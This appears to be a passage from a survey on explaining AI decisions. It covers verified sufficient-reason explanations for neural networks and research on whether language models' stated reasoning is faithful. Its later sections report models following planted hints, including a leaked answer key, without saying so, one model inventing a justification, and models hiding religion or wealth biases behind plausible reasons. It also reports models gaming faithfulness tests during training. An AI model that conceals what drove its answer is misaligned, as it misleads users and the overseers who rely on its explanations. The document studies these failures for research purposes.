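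Refaeli and colleagues explain that, even with a program that could test any single set, finding the shortest reason would take exponentially many tests in the worst case, under standard assumptions. The deletion algorithm avoids this by finding a reason with no unnecessary features, which may not be the shortest.

Worst-case results can overstate how hard a problem usually is. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, gives the example of the simplex method for optimisation, which can take exponential time in theory but hardly ever does in practice. Solvers have also handled fairly complex collections of trees, even though those are hard in theory too. However, in his 2026 overview Marques-Silva reports no observable improvement in computing unrestricted sufficient reasons for neural networks since the first experiments, published in 2019. Researchers have turned instead to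 weaker guarantees.

### Guarantees that hold only near the input

The most common relaxation lets the free features change only a little. The proof then covers only images in which no free pixel differs from the original by more than a set amount, usually written ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, each free pixel may become slightly lighter or darker. A set of pixels is sufficient within this distance if fixing them keeps the decision the same for all such images. Testing this is the same task as proving that a network resists small disturbances, and researchers have already built many *verifiers* for it.

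The restriction can change the reasons as well as make them easier to compute. When the facts are yes-or-no, we can restrict distance by limiting how many of them change. Suppose we consider only applicants who differ from Susan in at most one fact. {E} is now sufficient, because an applicant who lacks either her grades or her hometown still has the other. The explanation then omits both, including hometown, the protected feature. If two facts may change, {E} is no longer sufficient, and the reasons are again {E, G} and {E, R}. A short distance therefore hides the causes of an overdetermined decision, just as changing one fact at a time does.

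A network may give the same answer for every image within distance ε of the original. The empty set is then a sufficient explanation. A short explanation may therefore reflect a small ε rather than a simple decision.

A verifier usually works with ranges instead of individual cases. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this on a toy network with three inputs, set to 0, 1 and 1, and two output scores, 15 and 46. The network chooses the class with the higher score. To test whether the second and third inputs are sufficient, the verifier fixes both at 1, lets the first range from 0 to 1, and carries this range through the network's sums layer by layer. The first score ends up between 15 and 22 and the second between 46 and 55. These ranges don't overlap, so a single pass shows that the second class wins for all of the infinitely many values the first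 input could take.

Their method for larger networks is *abstraction and refinement*:

1. Merge neurons that behave alike, giving a much smaller network whose output is a range that always contains the original network's output.
2. Look for a sufficient reason in the small network. Anything sufficient there is also sufficient for the original.
3. If the small network can't confirm that a feature is unnecessary, the answer for the original is unknown. Split some merged neurons up again and retry.

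The explanation shrinks as the network grows, and a user can stop at any point and still have a valid sufficient set. If the program runs to the end, the set contains no unnecessary features. Bassan and colleagues also tested popular methods that estimate sufficiency by sampling, and found that most of the resulting sets were not sufficient.

### Freeing many features at once

Testing hundreds of pixels one after another is slow, but freeing several together is risky. Susan's grades and hometown are each unnecessary while the other stays fixed, yet freeing both could lose her the place. Boumazouza and colleagues solve this with a budget much like the college's points. Their program, FAME, replaces the network with straight-line bounds on its scores that hold within the allowed distance. These bounds limit how much each pixel could help a rival class, and the limits can be added up. If the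 total for a group of pixels is less than the chosen class's lead over every rival, the whole group can vary together. FAME then calculates tighter bounds for the remaining pixels and repeats the process.

The result is an *abstract* explanation. It is sufficient for the real network but may include unnecessary pixels, because the bounds are cautious and can make a pixel seem to matter when it doesn't. VERIX+, an earlier program that uses an exact verifier, can then remove these pixels. On one digit-recognising network, this step reduced the average explanation from 122 pixels to 114 but raised the total time from about 6 seconds to 34.

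*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) addresses larger networks, on which even good verifiers often run out of time. The usual practice is to keep a pixel in the explanation whenever the verifier can't finish testing it. The explanation remains sufficient, but nobody knows which of its pixels matter. De Palma and colleagues separate the pixels for which the verifier found a counterexample from those for which it reached no verdict, and let the undecided pixels vary in later tests, which makes counterexamples easier to find. They also save time by reusing work from one test in the next and by starting each search for a counterexample from the most promising case found so far.

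The table gives averages from both papers. In the rows from Boumazouza and colleagues, the comparison is VERIX+ and the new method is FAME without the final step. In the rows from De Palma and colleagues, the comparison is the usual definition and the new method is theirs. The figure in brackets in these rows is the number of pixels confirmed by a counterexample.

| Paper | Network and images | ε | Comparison: size, time | New method: size, time |
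|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boumazouza and colleagues | fully connected, digits | 0.05 | 280, 14 s | 225, 9 s |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | convolutional, digits | 0.05 | 160, 57 s | 122, 6 s |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | fully connected, traffic signs | 0.01 | 313, 56 s | 333, 5 s |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | convolutional, traffic signs | 0.01 | 338, 185 s | 322, 7 s |
| De Palma and colleagues | 3 layers, digits | 0.25 | 248, 45 min | 255 (160), 10 min |
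| De Palma and colleagues | 3 layers, small photographs | 0.03 | 461, 2.5 h | 462 (210), 19 min |
| De Palma and colleagues | 7 layers, digits | 0.25 | 452, 4 h | 457 (207), 74 min |
| De Palma and colleagues | 7 layers, small photographs | 0.06 | 731, 7.1 h | 733 (467), 1.8 h |

The two papers used different networks, distances and machines, so their times aren't comparable. Boumazouza and colleagues' explanations were larger on one of the four networks, although they describe them as consistently smaller. The seven-layer network of De Palma and colleagues has 17.2 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and 230,000 *activations*, the points where its behaviour can bend. The number of activations largely determines how hard a network is to verify. Their results for this network are averages over only three images. Under the usual definition, the verifier found no counterexamples on either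 of De Palma and colleagues' networks, so even after hours of computing it hadn't shown that any single pixel was needed.

The size of the explanations is a problem as well as speed. An explanation of 457 pixels covers 58% of a digit's 784 pixels, and De Palma and colleagues consider explanations of this size too coarse to be meaningful. They find the confirmed pixels more informative, which in one image point to a recognisable change from one digit to another. Much smaller networks can have shorter explanations, averaging 71 pixels for a network with 20 activations and ε at 0.1.

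### Reasons that are almost sufficient

Another way to shorten explanations is to tolerate some exceptions. A set of features is *probabilistically* sufficient if fixing it preserves the decision with at least a chosen probability, say 90%, when the other features take random values. If all combinations are equally likely, the college admits 15 of every 16 applicants (94%) who passed the exam, so {E} is enough to explain Susan's admission at the 90% level.

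{E} is shorter than {E, G} and again omits the grades and the hometown. Whether it reaches 90% depends on how likely each combination is. If most people who pass the exam are first-time applicants with low grades, no work experience and a modest hometown, {E} falls far short of 90%.

These explanations are also no easier to compute. Adding a true fact about Susan can lower the share of admissions, so removing features one at a time may miss a smaller set that would pass. Bassan, Huang and Katz report that finding a probabilistic reason with no unnecessary features is NP-hard even for decision trees, for which the exact version is easy. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, regard exact computation as unrealistic in most cases. They instead look for sets from which no single feature can be dropped, although dropping several at once might still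 work. They found these sets practical to compute and close to the exact ones.

Explaining a classifier as a whole can be easier than explaining a single decision. Bassan, Huang and Katz proved that the difficulty disappears when sufficiency is averaged over all cases instead of measured for one. An extra fact may make Susan's own result less predictable, but on average extra facts can only make results more predictable. If the cases come from a fixed dataset, one can then find, in reasonable time, a sufficient set in which every fact is needed, even for a neural network. The college could use this set to learn which facts its system relies on in general, but the set wouldn't give the reason for Susan's own admission.

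Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, reach much larger networks by shrinking the set of cases instead. They look for pixels that produce the original label when a fixed mask covers the rest of the image. This takes about six seconds per image on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, and doesn't require access to its internals. However, their basic definition only requires the label to hold under that one mask. In one example, a small patch of a photograph is enough for the label "ladybug" when the rest is masked, but uncovering a few more pixels changes the label to a kind of newt.

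### How far this is from language models

The largest network in the table has 17.2 million parameters and sorts small images into ten classes. PaLM, the 2022 model used in the early work on chains of thought, has about 31,000 times as many parameters. The theory provides no way to close this gap, because the hardness results of Bassan, Huang and Katz apply to every architecture at least as expressive as a simple neural network.

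*On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa and colleagues, 2021) computed sufficient sets of words for small networks that classify texts of up to 100 words as positive or negative. These networks represent each word as a list of numbers, and the proof lets the numbers for words outside the set vary slightly. The guarantee therefore again holds only within a certain distance, and many of the cases it covers don't correspond to any actual word.

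Apart from the problem of model size, it is hard to say what a guarantee for a chatbot should cover. If 20 words of an application letter may be replaced by any words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible letters, nearly all of them nonsense. Restricting the proof to sensible letters would require a definition of "sensible" that a solver can use. The decision also needs a definition, because a chatbot produces text, often partly at random. It may also write hundreds of words of reasoning before its verdict, and a proof would have to follow the computation through all of them.

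A guarantee is possible if the question is narrow enough. Suppose the college gives a language model only a form with Susan's five facts, always in the same wording, and sets it to answer "admit" or "refuse" without randomness. Someone can then run the model on all 32 versions of the form and work out the sufficient reasons from its answers, without looking inside it. With 20 facts this would take about a million runs. The guarantee would be exact for that form, but it would not cover a form with different wording or one extra sentence about the applicant.

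## How a language model produces its stated reasons

Running 32 versions of a form through a language model would show which facts guarantee its verdict, but most people who want to know the reason for a verdict just read what the model wrote.

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. For Susan, the text starts with the college's instructions and her file. The model might continue with "She", then "passed", and some sentences later "admit", so the same computation produces both the reasoning and the verdict.

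The blog post *What Is Reasoning* illustrates this with GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model with *open weights*, which means anyone can download its parameters. The model writes both its working and its final answer as plain text, and it has learned to put a different marker before each. Ordinary software uses these markers to send the two parts to different places.

When the model generates the word "admit", its input includes both Susan's file and the finished reasoning, and either can influence the verdict. No step compares the reasoning with the computation behind the verdict. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges that there is no particular reason a reported chain of thought must match the real process.

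### Trace, answer and later explanation

A language model can give reasons in its reasoning trace, in the answer shown to the user, or in an explanation the user asks for afterwards. The model writes the trace before stating a verdict, so the trace can affect the outcome. It then writes the answer with the trace in its context, and may repeat, shorten or omit the reasons given there. If someone later asks "Why did you admit Susan?", the verdict is already part of the conversation, and the model writes a reply that fits it.

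The model may not have its trace when it writes this reply. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, the system carries the questions and answers from each step of a conversation into the next but discards the reasoning. A model in that position has to explain its verdict from Susan's file and its earlier answer. Other systems keep the trace. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's corresponding guide for Claude, developers send an encrypted copy of the full reasoning back with later messages.

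Users of these companies' models don't see the raw trace. OpenAI offers a summary on request. Anthropic provides at most a summary, written by a different model, and many Claude models return no reasoning text unless the developer asks for it. The reasoning shown on screen may therefore be another model's account, which adds another point at which Susan's hometown could be left out. Because raw traces are hidden, outside researchers mostly have to use open-weight models to examine them.

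### Changing the trace to see whether the answer changes

To test whether a verdict causally depends on the trace, researchers change the trace, keep the question the same, and check whether the model still reaches the same verdict.

Lanham and colleagues set out the basic tests in 2023, using a model with 175 billion parameters and eight collections of multiple-choice questions. The traces averaged only four sentences.

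The researchers cut the trace short at different points, keeping anywhere from none of its sentences to all of them, and asked for an answer each time. The trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three collections of school science questions, and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

*Inserting an error.* Another model rewrote one sentence of the trace to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, which is 7.2% of the population. After the edit changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, didn't find it among the options, and chose 4.67%, so its answer clearly depended on the text. Across the eight collections, this test gave nearly the same ranking as cutting the trace short.

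A reasoning trace might help only because a longer text gives the model more computation before it answers. To check this, the researchers replaced the whole trace with rows of dots. The dots didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit had to come from the words. In a related test, another model paraphrased the trace, and accuracy stayed about the same. This makes it unlikely that useful information was hidden in the trace's exact phrasing.

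Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by checking how often the answer changed when the trace was missing. In seven of the eight collections, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. On simple sums, larger models depended less on the trace, and models also depended less on it when the sums were easier. A natural explanation is that a model relies less on written steps when it can find the answer without them.

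### Difficult tasks make the trace matter more

Jia and Mu, in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (September 2026), tested this explanation on a larger scale. Their main experiments used Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, and went as follows:

1. Collect questions that the model answers correctly with at least three written steps.
2. Alter one step, a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the trace. The alteration might change a number or confidently assert a wrong answer.
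3. Delete everything after the altered step and make the model continue from there.
4. Classify the result. The model may carry on as if the error weren't there, point out the error and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer.

The model has to continue the damaged text because a fresh request for an answer would let it start again from the question. The 7,691 traces yielded 21,238 continuations.

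| Questions | Accuracy with no alteration | Ignored the error | Corrected it openly | Followed it to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Knowledge of academic subjects | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The harder the questions were for the model, the more often an error in the trace led to a wrong answer. But the original experiments altered numbers only in the school mathematics problems, so the type of error might have caused the difference. Jia and Mu therefore altered numbers in hard arithmetic problems too. The model followed the error in 64.5% of these cases, compared with 3.9% in school mathematics. Inserting false statements instead of wrong numbers raised the school mathematics figure only to 6.5%.

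In Jia and Mu's statistical analysis, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of error for 0.8%. Still, the jump from 3.9% to 64.5% is larger than the usual effect of difficulty. False statements misled the model in only 18.6% of the hard arithmetic cases, and altered numbers did so in 16% to 19% of cases on logic and counting puzzles. Jia and Mu consider a comparison within the academic questions their cleanest evidence. These questions all have the same format and received the same kinds of alteration, yet the share of errors the model followed ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in the global facts category.

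Some of the classifications are uncertain. A second language model classified whether the tested model had ignored an error or corrected it, and rewording the second model's instructions moved the share of "ignored" among those cases from 4% to 89%. The share of errors followed is steadier, but the automatic labels overstated it for the puzzles, giving 44% where human annotators found 24% in a random sample. The annotators found 15% for the academic questions and none for school mathematics, so the order of the three groups stays the same.

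Meta's Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern at higher rates, from 12.4% in school mathematics to 65.5% on the puzzles. A small DeepSeek model specially trained in reasoning followed far fewer errors, at most 16.8% in any group, and its rates didn't rise steadily with difficulty. All three models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and Jia and Mu tested none of 70 billion or more. How far the pattern extends to the large reasoning models now in use is still unknown.

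If it does extend to them, the college's rule would be a poor case for finding traces that affect the answer. A capable model could probably apply a rule with five facts without writing anything down, and an error in its trace would then have little effect.

### Why the results are hard to interpret

Overdetermination can hide a model's dependence on its trace, just as it hides dependence on a single fact. Suppose someone changes "her grades are high" to "her grades are low" in Susan's trace, and the model continues: "But she comes from a rich hometown, so she qualifies." The model took the altered sentence into account and admitted her for her other sufficient reason. The test records only the unchanged verdict, which seems to show that the model didn't need the trace. Changing "rich hometown" to "modest hometown" in the second applicant's trace leaves no other sufficient reason for admission,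 so the same model would reject that applicant.

A model can settle on its answer well before a long trace ends. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut the traces of three open-weight reasoning models after every sentence and measured how confident the model was in its answer at each point. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the *commitment boundary*. Gemma-4-26B often reached it after 13% to 23% of the trace, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. The models then kept writing, often appearing to question or recheck the result, but this had little or no effect on the answer.

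To confirm this, Scalena and colleagues altered a fifth of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces for competition mathematics problems. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when the altered numbers came after the boundary, and in 61% when they came before it. These figures don't measure how often a trace is useless from the start, because the study left out cases where the model could answer correctly without one.

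A model that gives the same answer after researchers cut its trace past the boundary may still be using the trace, because it may be copying the result from the part that remains. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) suggests this explanation. When its researchers cut short the traces of open-weight models on mathematical problems, the share of correct answers closely followed the share of shortened traces that already stated the answer. If the model is copying, its answer depends completely on the trace, though not on the removed sentences.

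A changed answer can also mislead. Cutting a trace removes information the model needs, whatever role the reasoning played. *CRoS* (2026) reports on models that were rewarded in training when their answers changed under these tests. Models rewarded for changes after cuts tended to write less informative traces that often failed to derive the answer, which left them closer to guessing. Models rewarded for changes after inserted errors explored less and corrected themselves less. Both habits can raise the score, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean a better explanation.

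Giving one model's trace to another provides clearer evidence that a trace's content can steer an answer. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) used a model to delete explicitly stated answers from traces for 100 medical calculations, then gave the same traces to five other models. Agreement between the models rose from 25% to as much as 66%, and some of the new agreement was on wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B was right 43% of the time with its own traces and 24% of the time with those of a much weaker model. Copying a stated answer can't easily explain these results, so the models were probably following the steps in the traces.

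### When the trace and the shown answer differ

A reader who sees only a model's answer can't use its reasoning trace, even if the trace determines the answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) compared the traces and answers of 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, each combined with six kinds of misleading hint. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong option. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured it, another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and another that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key.

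Young analysed the 10,506 cases in which the model chose that option. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a companion paper on the same data, counted only cases in which the model had also answered differently without the hint, and found 10,276. The hint therefore seems to have changed the answer in nearly all of these cases.

The trace and the answer *diverge*, in Young's sense, when the trace contains at least one keyword associated with the hint and the shown answer contains none. The keywords are "professor", "expert" and "authority" for the professor hint, and "unauthorized", "stolen", "leaked" and "confidential" for the answer-key hint.

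| Keyword in the trace | Keyword in the shown answer | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| yes | no (divergence) | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| no | yes | 48 | 0.5% |
| no | no | 1,236 | 11.8% |

Models often mentioned a hint in the trace but not in the answer, and almost never did the reverse. The rate of this divergence ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, and exceeded 80% for five of the 12 models. It also varied by hint. Models often credited the professor openly (38.7% divergence) but rarely admitted to following their own supposed earlier answer (72.2%).

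These percentages don't measure how often models give false reasons, because an answer that gives no reasons can also count as divergence. In most cases from the models with high rates, the shown answer was a single letter, which was a reasonable reply because the prompt had asked the model to select exactly one answer. These cases counted as divergence because a single letter can't contain a keyword.

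Young also read more than 60 cases closely and found some that are more troubling. One question concerned diabetic patients with urinary catheters. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its trace that high blood sugar encourages bacteria, which supported a different option from the one in the hint. The answer it showed followed the hint and justified it with a physiological mechanism, involving diluted urine, that appeared nowhere in the trace. Readers who see only a letter can tell that an explanation is missing, but this answer gave them an invented one. Young does not report how many answers across the whole set contained such inventions.

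Keyword matching also misses paraphrases, such as a remark that the person asking seems knowledgeable. It can match by accident too, since the list includes common words like "source" and "sequence" and a typical trace runs to more than 4,000 tokens. About 6.5% of the outputs hit a length limit, which may have cut off an acknowledgement, but Young estimates that this could shift the overall rate by about three percentage points at most. Finally, the comparison is between two generated texts, so a trace that mentions the professor when the answer doesn't is more informative than the answer, but it may still describe the model's computation wrongly.

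### Influences that act before the trace

The tests that edit a trace all leave the question unchanged, so they can't detect which parts of the question shaped the trace. In the earlier example, the model writes more favourably about Susan because of her rich hometown but mentions only her exam and grades. Editing the sentence about grades could reverse its verdict, and another model given the same trace would probably admit her too. These results would show that the verdict depends on the trace, but they wouldn't reveal the hometown's influence, because Susan comes from the same town in every run.

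Jia and Mu say that their method measures whether the written steps constrain the answer, not whether they reflect the model's internal computation. Lanham and colleagues also had no independent access to the model's real reasoning, so they could not say how much weight each of their tests deserved.

A trace can also have one of the two properties and lack the other. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) took traces that an earlier test had classed as unfaithful because they didn't mention a hint, and replaced each with three dots. If the answer changed, the trace counted as faithful by this second measure, even though it didn't mention the hint. To find out what a trace omits, researchers have to change the input, for instance by giving Susan a modest hometown, and check whether the trace mentions what changed the answer.

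## Testing whether stated reasons name what moved the decision

If changing one part of the input changes a model's decision, the decision depended on that part, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Researchers can check this without seeing inside the model by running it on both versions of the input and comparing its decisions with its explanations. The tests differ mainly in what researchers change, which may be a planted hint, a single word, a fact about a person or several facts at once.

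### Planted hints

In 2023, besides reordering the answer options, Turpin and colleagues planted cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. According to Young, these cues also shifted the answers without appearing in the reasoning. Later hint tests, including Young's, follow this approach and measure how often the reasoning trace acknowledges a hint in cases where the hint changed the answer.

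*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to two reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

Young's own results are more favourable. The 12 open-weight models he tested acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of such cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 was tested in both studies and scored 74.8% in this one, almost twice its earlier result. Young suggests explanations for the difference: his hints were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed, and his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements.

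Acknowledgement rates depend heavily on the judge. For the figures above, Claude Sonnet 4 decided which traces acknowledged the hint. A second procedure searched for key phrases first and passed only the unclear traces to three other models. It gave an overall rate of 82.6%, and a rate of 98.9% for Qwen3.5-27B, compared with 68.3% under Claude Sonnet 4. An acknowledgement rate therefore describes a combination of model, hint and judge rather than the model alone.

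The kind of hint made a large difference too:

| Source of the hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The automated grading system | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

Models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that applied social pressure. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern holds generally, tests that use only misleading hints overstate how often models disclose what influenced them.

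Commercial models can also follow hints without mentioning them. On the medical questions in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a hint towards a wrong answer made Claude switch to that answer in 77% of cases, ChatGPT in 72% and Gemini in 82%. Claude acknowledged misleading hints about half the time, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues) argues that hint tests no longer work on the strongest models. It reports that Claude Opus 4 began to reliably ignore the planted cues and that Anthropic retired the measure for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Resistance to hints is welcome, but it leaves the test with no cases to examine, so it doesn't show that the model's explanations have become more faithful. The medical results suggest that some hints still worked on some commercial models. But the low figures of 25% and 39% come from two models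 that their makers have since replaced.

### Inserted words

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues inserted a word into the input and ran the model again. They called the new explanation unfaithful if the label had changed but the explanation didn't contain the word. Unlike a hint, which tells the model what to answer, an inserted word alters the case only slightly, which is closer to how one applicant's file differs from another's.

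A program trained to find damaging insertions exposed an unfaithful explanation for up to 46.38% of the cases in a dataset. Counting random insertions that also worked raised the maximum to 59.04%. Because these figures come from a deliberate search, they measure how often some insertion could expose the model, not how many of its ordinary explanations were false. The models were also small and had learned to imitate human explanations.

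*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The text describes an older man sweeping the ground and another person entering a building, and the question is whether the man is outdoors. The model gave a 99.8% probability to the answer that the text doesn't settle this. When the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", it gave a 93.8% probability to the answer that he is outdoors. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. Few readers would object to that explanation or guess that mentioning the building's colour had changed the answer.

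The test has a loophole. A model can pass it every time by copying the whole input into its explanation, since the copy always contains the inserted word. Siegel, Camburu and colleagues addressed this in *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) by asking whether explanations mention influential words *more often* than words with little influence. Their measure used the change in the model's probabilities, which companies don't always make available. The 2025 paper by Siegel and colleagues introduced a simpler version called *Phi-CCT*, which needs only two yes-or-no facts about each insertion:

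- *Influence*: did the insertion change the model's decision?
- *Mention*: does the explanation written after the insertion include the inserted word?

Phi-CCT is the correlation between influence and mention over many insertions. Suppose the college adds a different word to each of 100 application files and gets these invented results:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision changed | 15 | 5 | 20 |
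| Decision stayed the same | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

If we call the four inner cells a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the formula is:

> Phi-CCT = (a × d − b × c) / √((a + b) × (c + d) × (a + c) × (b + d))

For these counts, the numerator is 15 × 75 − 5 × 5 = 1,100 and the denominator is √(20 × 80 × 20 × 80) = 1,600, so the score is 0.69. A score of 1 would mean that the model mentioned a word exactly when that word had changed the decision, and 0 would mean that whether it mentioned a word was unrelated to whether the word had changed the decision.

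The older test uses only the top row, so it gives this model 15 out of 20, or 75%. A model that copied out every file would get 20 out of 20, but its bottom row would be 80 and 0, so the numerator of the Phi-CCT formula would be 20 × 0 − 0 × 80 = 0. Strictly, the correlation is undefined because the model mentions every word. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses the same four cells to reward models in training.

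Phi-CCT has its own weakness, because its score depends on how often the inserted words matter. Suppose the 20 influential words came with 1,600 harmless ones instead of 80, and the model still mentioned three quarters of the influential words and one in 16 of the harmless ones. Its score would fall from 0.69 to 0.30, although its explanations would be as accurate as before. Influence is this rare in some experiments. On one dataset, only 1.4% of Siegel and colleagues' insertions changed their Qwen model's answer. Under these conditions, unnecessary mentions lower the score more than omissions do, so it favours short explanations.

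Siegel and colleagues propose another measure, F-AUROC, to avoid this. They ask the model for explanations at several levels of detail, from very concise to very comprehensive, and record the shares of influential and uninfluential words it mentions at each level. The score runs from 0.5, when the mentions carry no information, to 1, when the model can mention every influential word and no uninfluential ones.

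Among 75 models from 13 families, those that were more accurate on the underlying tasks tended to score higher on every measure, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family. Siegel and colleagues caution that these were common-sense questions, on which an accurate model has little reason to give an explanation that differs from the real basis for its answer. A college's model that favoured rich towns would have more reason to do so, because a faithful explanation would be embarrassing.

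### Changed concepts

People who worry about a decision usually want to know whether gender, religion or income affected it, and seldom whether a stray adjective did. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) changes such concepts directly. In the opening example, GPT-3.5 chooses between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 runs, it chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations often cited skills, personality and age, but never gender. When the genders were swapped and everything else stayed the same, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

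To measure this systematically, Matton and colleagues have GPT-4o list the concepts in a question and write new versions in which one concept is different or missing. The tested model answers each version 50 times. This yields two numbers for every concept:

- The *causal effect* is how far the model's distribution of answers moves when the concept changes. The researchers measure the distance by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions, and average it over the alternative versions.
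- The *explanation-implied effect* is the share of explanations that present the concept as having influenced the answer.

The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between these two numbers across its concepts. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man who are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, the rich man double-checks the oven temperature, and the model has to say who is generally incompetent. GPT-4o's results were:

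| Concept | Causal effect | Explanation-implied effect |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| How wealthy each man was | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had little effect on the decision, and never their wealth, which had the most. The simple correlation between the two columns is −0.5. Matton and colleagues' statistical model, which also uses the other questions, gives a score of −0.34.

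GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and gave the ambiguity of the question as its reason. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, the question was just as ambiguous, but the model frequently chose the man who asked for help. The hidden influence was likely a caution about judging social groups, learned in safety training, and not simply prejudice. That caution may be desirable, but the model's stated reason was incomplete.

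On average, the explanations did better than this example suggests. For questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. For medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. All six scores and their 90% intervals are positive, which means the models tended to cite influential concepts more than others. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, scored highest in both sets, contrary to the trend Siegel and colleagues found, but with only 30 questions in each set, the intervals overlap too much to support a ranking.

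Even so, the individual failures could matter to a patient. One medical question concerns a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice and refuses food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but Claude never mentioned it when explaining that answer. It always mentioned her vital signs, which had about a fifth as much effect. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced all three models.

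### Biases that the reasoning leaves out

A researcher has to think of a concept before testing it. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automate that step too. They search for *unverbalized biases*, which are factors that systematically shift a model's decisions but that its reasoning rarely cites. They use "bias" for any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair. Their program works as follows:

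1. A language model reads 30 sample files and suggests concepts that might affect the decision.
2. For each concept, a language model writes two versions of a file, one that promotes the concept and one that removes or reverses it.
3. The tested model decides on both versions, writing out its reasoning.
4. A statistical test checks whether the concept shifts decisions in one direction.
5. Another model reads the reasoning in the pairs where the decision changed. If more than 30% of them cite the concept as a factor, the program drops it.

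The statistical test is *McNemar's test*, which uses only the pairs with different decisions. Suppose the college prepares two versions of 1,000 files, one with a rich hometown and one with a modest hometown, and the model makes the same decision on both versions of 900 files. For the other 100, it admits only the rich version 70 times and only the modest version 30 times. If the hometown had no effect, random variation should produce about as many changes in each direction. The test squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum, which gives (70 − 30)² / 100 = 16. Without an effect, a result above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time. Arcuschin and colleagues use a stricter limit because they test many concepts, and some would otherwise pass by chance.

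The test covered seven models and three tasks, using 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. In the loan task, paired files were identical except for one sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 93 extra approvals in 2,500. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in the file it rejected and an acceptable weakness in the file it approved. Each explanation looks reasonable by itself, so a loan officer who saw only one of the files would have no reason to be suspicious.

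In the university task, four of the seven models favoured applicants from racial or ethnic minorities by 2.6 to 5.8 points, usually without citing race or ethnicity. Across the three tasks, every unverbalized gender effect favoured women and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. The program also found influences that few auditors would think to test for. QwQ-32B favoured job applicants who knew Spanish, although the job didn't require it, and two Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone.

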